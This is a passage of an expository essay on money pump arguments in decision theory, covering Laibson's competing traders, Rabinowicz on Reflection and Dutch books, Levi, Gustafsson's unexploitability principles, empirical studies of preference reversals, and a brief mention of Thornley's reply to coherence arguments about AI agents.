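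The philosopher Johanna Thoma has raised a related worry, which Gustafsson discusses. Backward induction makes sense if Mr. S. aims at each moment to get the best of what is still open to him, whereas criticising his whole series of choices makes sense if he aims to do well by his preferences over what was open at the start. Thoma argues that a money pump argument fails if it relies on both standards. Gustafsson sees no problem, because the two never conflict for someone who obeys expected utility theory. He therefore takes a conflict as a sign that something is wrong with the preferences. His reply is fair if both standards bind everyone, but a resolute chooser accepts only the second, and he isn't required to satisfy both just because other people can.

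### When exploiters compete

Mr. S. deals with a single department head, who sets his own price. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example in which exploiters have rivals. His consumer's preferences change from day to day rather than being cyclic. She starts with 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Each day she gives later consumption half the weight of that day's, but she wrongly expects that tomorrow she will weight the last two days equally.

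| | Today | Tomorrow | Day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| She starts with | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One trader: after the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| One trader: after the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| Competing traders: after the first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Competing traders: after the second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The agent is willing to make each trade when it comes. If there is only one trader, she ends up with less on every day than she had at the start. If traders compete, they have to offer her better prices, and she ends up with what she had at the start.

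Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove this more generally. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. They assume that her preferences are time-separable, meaning roughly that the value of consumption at one time does not depend on consumption at other times. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives a different condition that provides the same protection. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, find that money pumps become plausible when there are trading costs, but only if people mispredict their own behaviour.

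Gustafsson says that competition would reduce each exploiter's profit but the victims would still lose their money. In Laibson's example the victims keep their money, because profits fall through better prices for them. The theorem does not directly cover Mr. S.'s cycle, but if rival department heads undercut one another on the last swap, its price should fall towards zero.

Competition does not prevent every kind of harm. Laibson also describes a consumer who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three successive days and correctly predicts her later choices. She knows that tomorrow she will take from the last day's units, so she consumes more today and ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so nobody has taken anything from her. But by her preferences on each day, she would have been better off not trading.

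In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden (2004) models rational traders who compete to profit from consumers whose preferences may be unstable or incoherent. He wanted to know whether the case for markets still holds if people have no coherent preferences for markets to satisfy. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he says he started from a hunch that it does.

Sugden therefore judges the economy by the opportunities it gives people, and his criterion, as he later describes it, does not refer to preferences. In equilibrium the economy meets this criterion, and Sugden suggests that the overall effects of money pumps are benign when exploiters compete. Because this claim is about opportunity, it can be true even if Laibson's second consumer wishes every day that she had never traded.

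## Whether being exploitable shows irrationality

Even if the upfront pump works and Mr. S. pays a dollar for a contract he could have kept for free, defenders of the argument still have to show that losing the dollar is evidence of a fault in his preferences.

Schick did not think that being exploitable shows irrationality. He ended his 1986 paper by agreeing that cyclic preferences are incoherent, but he said this is because they violate transitivity, not because someone can exploit them. He also admitted that he had no account of what makes a principle a criterion of coherence. This leaves open why someone with cyclic preferences should care about transitivity, which the money pump seemed to explain.

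### Good reasons for exploitable beliefs

Rabinowicz argues that we should judge preferences and beliefs by their consequences and by the reasons behind them. The person who ranks a hundred options by a hundred criteria has a reason for each of her preferences. If the reasons are good enough, the risk of losing money may not make the preferences irrational.

He supports this by comparing cycles with violations of a principle that philosophers call Reflection. It requires a person's present beliefs to match the beliefs she expects to have later. If P is her probability now and P′ is her probability at some later time, then for any proposition H,

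P(H | P′(H) = k) = k

So she should think rain 30% likely now, on the supposition that tomorrow she will think it 30% likely. This seems reasonable unless she has grounds to distrust her future self. Suppose a gambler thinks there is a one in five chance that someone will brainwash him tonight. If that happens, tomorrow he will give the red horse a 1/2 probability of winning, but he now thinks the probability is 3/4 even if he is brainwashed. He seems right to violate Reflection in this way.

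Yet the philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that a bookie can make a sure profit from such a person. In a version with Rabinowicz's numbers, the gambler buys two tickets today. One costs $1 and pays $5 if the brainwashing happens. The other costs $15 and pays $20 if red wins, but is refunded if the brainwashing doesn't happen. If it does happen, the bookie buys the second ticket back tomorrow for $10. Each price is fair by the gambler's beliefs at the time.

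| | Ticket on brainwashing | Ticket on red | Sale tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainwashing, red wins | +$4 | +$5 | −$10 | −$1 |
| Brainwashing, red loses | +$4 | −$15 | +$10 | −$1 |
| No brainwashing | −$1 | refund | no offer | −$1 |

Foresight doesn't protect the gambler from a persistent bookie. Suppose that after a brainwashing the bookie will offer $10 for a promise to pay $20 if red wins, whatever the gambler does today, and that the bookie adds a ten-cent bonus to every deal. Refusing today's tickets won't stop the gambler from accepting tomorrow's offer, and each ticket is now worth ten cents more to him than it costs. So he buys both and ends up 70 or 80 cents poorer.

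Rabinowicz concludes that exploitability does not by itself prove irrationality. But he points out that the comparison has a weakness, since the gambler expects his mind to deteriorate, whereas Mr. S. expects his preferences to stay as they are. Mr. S. therefore cannot use the gambler's excuse. The comparison does show that the money pump argument needs a further premise, one that counts against Mr. S. but not against the gambler.

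### Was keeping the contract an option?

The premise might be that Mr. S. could have kept his contract, whereas the gambler cannot control what he will do after being brainwashed. But the philosopher Isaac Levi denied that Mr. S. could have kept it. Levi's *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002) argues that money pumps do not prove that cyclic preferences are irrational.

As Rabinowicz reports the argument, someone who accepts a whole Dutch book at once could have refused every bet and been better off whatever happened. Mr. S. never turns down an option like that. At the first offer he can only predict what he will do at the second and third, so he can never make a single choice to refuse all three. Levi compares Mr. S.'s payments to a tax on cyclic preferences, and says that having to pay a tax does not make someone irrational.

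Rabinowicz replied in 2006 by changing the set-up so that Mr. S. could settle all his answers at the start, but still deals with the offers one at a time. He could then refuse every offer, as the victim of a Dutch book can, and both victims lose money because they never consider all the offers together. Rabinowicz takes both arguments to support the advice that if you want to be able to make decisions one at a time, you had better avoid cyclic preferences and obey the laws of probability. The advice matters more for decisions spread over time, because those are harder to make all together.

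Rabinowicz had changed his mind about Dutch books. In 2000 he thought that falling for a set of simultaneous bets would prove that something was deeply wrong with a person, though he doubted that anyone with a little logical insight would accept them. By 2006 he thought that no argument of this kind could show that a requirement is rational in itself. He still believed that transitivity has a strong claim to be such a requirement, but on other grounds.

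Gustafsson accepts that Mr. S.'s choice at the first offer seems rational, given his preferences. He blames the preferences, because they prevent Mr. S. from securing A. Levi could answer that a taste for champagne also costs money, and nobody calls it irrational. But the champagne drinker gets champagne for her money. Mr. S. gets only the contract he already had, which is a better complaint against him than the fact that he pays.

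### Exploitation as a symptom

Perhaps the loss matters only as a symptom of inconsistency. The philosopher David Lewis took this view of Dutch books, in a passage that Levy quotes. Lewis grants that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that people can refuse to do business with them. But he objects that a vulnerable person has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction".

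That diagnosis is vulnerable to Schick's point about values that do not add up. Someone can like each of three bets and dislike the three together without contradicting himself. Rabinowicz uses the same point against a similar suggestion by the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

In 2013, Gustafsson returned to Davidson and colleagues' first complaint about cyclic preferences, that Mr. S. has no satisfactory choice when all three contracts are available. This choice involves no exploiter and no later offer, so neither foresight nor a plan seems to help him.

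Levy, who denies that preferences between pairs settle a choice among three, argues that the old objections return in new forms. Where critics had said that exploiters are rare, Levy says that people with cyclic preferences are rarely stuck with an unsatisfactory choice. For example, the traveller whose preferences run in a circle through home, Rome and mountaineering can happily choose Rome from all three. Critics had also said that a little forethought defeats the pump, and in the same way Mr. S. can decide in advance how to handle three-way choices.

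The traveller is a doubtful example, because a finer description of her outcomes removes the cycle. Levy therefore also considers someone who must treat C-rather-than-A and C-rather-than-B as equivalent, so that her cycle is real. He says she may still see C differently when she has to turn down both A and B to get it. But if it makes no difference which of the two she turns down, it is hard to see why turning down both should matter.

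However, a rule that Gustafsson considers in later work, from 2022, gives Levy some support. The rule is for choosing from a whole set, and it excludes an option only if the chooser prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything she prefers that option to. It excludes only A− from the set of A, A−, B and C, because Mr. S. prefers A both to A− and to B, the only option to which he prefers A−. If this rule is right, someone with cyclic preferences can still make a rational three-way choice, and the case against Mr. S. has to come from the series of trades.

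Adrian Piper also thinks the series is essential, but for a different reason. *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* argues that a single choice cannot be cyclic. Whichever of the three contracts Mr. S. picks is the one he most prefers at that moment, so he can have a conflicting preference only if he makes another choice at another time. This would keep Schick's and McClennen's proposals relevant, since they rely on remembering past choices and planning future ones.

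The argument assumes that people have only the preferences their choices reveal. Piper attributes this view to Davidson and colleagues, but they treated a preference as a lasting disposition, and Mr. S. can have three dispositions at once. Piper does not hold the view herself, and she suggests in a note that the difficulty of revealing inconsistent preferences in a single act is reason enough to reject it.

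### Two principles to close the gap

Gustafsson's 2022 book returns to exploitation and states the missing steps as two principles. The first, the Principle of Unexploitability, applies to a person who would end up with X if she refused all of an exploiter's offers, and with X− if she followed another plan, where X− is X with a sure loss of something she cares about. Under this principle, it is irrational for her to follow the second plan if she prefers X to X−, knows what offers are coming and can follow either plan.

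Gustafsson counts a plan as available only if the person can follow it intentionally. This suggests an excuse for the gambler, who arguably cannot follow a plan that brainwashing would ruin. Mr. S. faces no similar obstacle, although Levi would say that Mr. S. too can only predict his later choices.

The second is the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, on which preferences that would force a person into irrationality in any situation are irrational in every situation. Without it, the money pump argument would show irrationality only in people who actually meet an exploiter, and someone with cyclic preferences could be rational just because her colleagues happen to be honest.

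The usual objection is that pumps hardly ever occur. Christensen (1996) describes the equivalent complaint about Dutch books. Many people don't see how guaranteed betting losses could support rules about belief, because there are no clever bookies who know their degrees of belief and can force them to bet. This objection doesn't apply to Gustafsson's argument, which requires only that a pump be possible. He does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to do any harm, or that avoiding them is useful. He concedes, though, that even the possibility of a pump is a substantial assumption, since some outcomes may be unable to occur in the order that a pump requires.

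But the second principle does little to show that Mr. S. is irrational unless we also accept the first. Rabinowicz can agree that luck makes no difference to whether Mr. S. is rational, because he would say that Mr. S. may be rational in every situation, including the one in which he pays. So the disagreement is about whether it is always irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept. Gustafsson treats the claim that it is always irrational as the main assumption of money pump arguments.

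### Evidence on real losses

The rarity of money pumps matters more if the objection to cyclic preferences is that they harm people. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched for studies of money pumps and intransitive preferences and found 107 articles. None showed that anyone had been continually exploited because of intransitive choices among three or more options.

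They found more evidence of preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery ticket over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose someone prefers a ticket with a good chance of a small prize to one with a poor chance of a large prize, but values the first at $3 and the second at $5. A trader can sell her the second ticket for $5, swap it for the first, and then buy the first back for $3. She has lost $2 and has no ticket.

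Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only four tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In those four, the researchers traded against participants who reversed their preferences.

- In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after the ninth round.
- In another, the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two trades, and from 55 to 1 after three trades in a group with no limit.
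- In a third, reversals disappeared in all but 2 of 54 participants after three rounds.
- In the fourth, reversals were already uncommon and became no rarer, but the average cost of each one fell by 39%.

Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 decision researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved further scrutiny. They warn that this lack of evidence does not show that incoherence is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or may have found none and struggled to publish that result.

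These results suggest that endless money pumps don't happen in practice. They are less relevant to Mr. S., because a preference reversal is an inconsistency between people's choices and the prices they set, not a cycle among three options. The results also don't show that the people who were losing money had rational preferences. Most of them stopped reversing their preferences once it cost them money, which is roughly what a defender of the money pump argument would advise.

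Arkes and colleagues go further and argue that violating transitivity can be beneficial. They cite a model in which an animal can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one unit in each period and dies if it runs out. In a safe patch, it has a 50% chance of finding two units. In two slightly dangerous patches, the chance is 55% in one and 75% in the other. When the animal's reserves are between 15 and 38, it does best to choose the 55% patch over the safe one, the 75% patch over the 55% one, and the safe patch over the 75% one.

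The animal can probably forage safely today because it can go to the rich patch nearby if it does badly later. But then foraging safely with a rich patch nearby is a different prospect from foraging safely without one. The model shows that choices can look cyclic for good reasons, as the traveller's did, but it isn't an example of a real cycle that is worth having.

Some AI safety researchers have made a similar claim about losses. They argue that advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility, because otherwise they would be liable to follow strategies that are worse for them than some available alternative. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem implies this. He argues that money pumps do not rule out agents with gaps in their preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor are indifferent.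 Such an agent can avoid the losses by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. This policy violates separability, so Gustafsson would not accept it as a reply.

### Endless offers

If one possible situation is enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational, defenders of expected utility theory cannot dismiss strange situations in which their own preferences lead to a loss. Suppose someone prefers more money to less. She holds A, and an exploiter offers to swap it for A+, which is A plus a little money, then A+ for A++, and so on without end. She can stop whenever she likes and keep what she has gained. Each swap looks like an improvement, but if she accepts every offer, she must give back all her gains and pay a little extra, which leaves her with A−, or A minus a little money.

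Gustafsson answers that rationality cannot require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, she would predict at the first offer that she will accept all the rest and end up with A−. She prefers A to A−, so she should refuse the first offer, which contradicts the assumption that she must accept every one.

This leaves open whether she may accept every offer. To show that she may not, he adds a more cautious form of backward induction. It forbids choosing an option if some rationally permissible way of continuing from it ends worse than anything that could rationally follow from the alternative. If accepting every offer were permissible, accepting the first could rationally lead to A−, while refusing it gives her A. She would then have to refuse the first offer, so accepting every offer is not permissible.

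She still needs to know when to stop. She can't always take the first way out of such a series, because the exploiter could begin by offering to go away for a small fee. Gustafsson suggests that she should turn down the fee and walk away with A. Any reason to carry on would lead her either to go through all the offers or to stop at some arbitrary point, such as after the seventeenth. But she would have no reason to stop there, since the next offer is better still.

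On this answer nobody exploits her, but she passes up money she could certainly have had. Gustafsson accepts this. He says that money pump arguments would prove too much if passing up a sure benefit counted as a sign of irrationality, so only exploitation should count. By this standard, passing up a sure gain does not show that the person with cyclic preferences in Rabinowicz's 2001 paper is irrational.

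A lot depends on this distinction. Suppose we change the upfront pump so that Mr. S. starts with A−. He can keep it, or give it up for a choice between taking B and going on to a last choice between C and A. The same backward reasoning leads him to keep A−. He faces the same outcomes in the same order and finishes with the same contract, but now he has only passed up a dollar, whereas in the original pump he paid one. Gustafsson can reply that he needs only one situation that shows Mr. S.'s preferences to be irrational, and that giving an exploiter something for nothing is also worrying. The exploiter's gain matters to the department head, but it is less clear why it should decide whether Mr. S. is rational.
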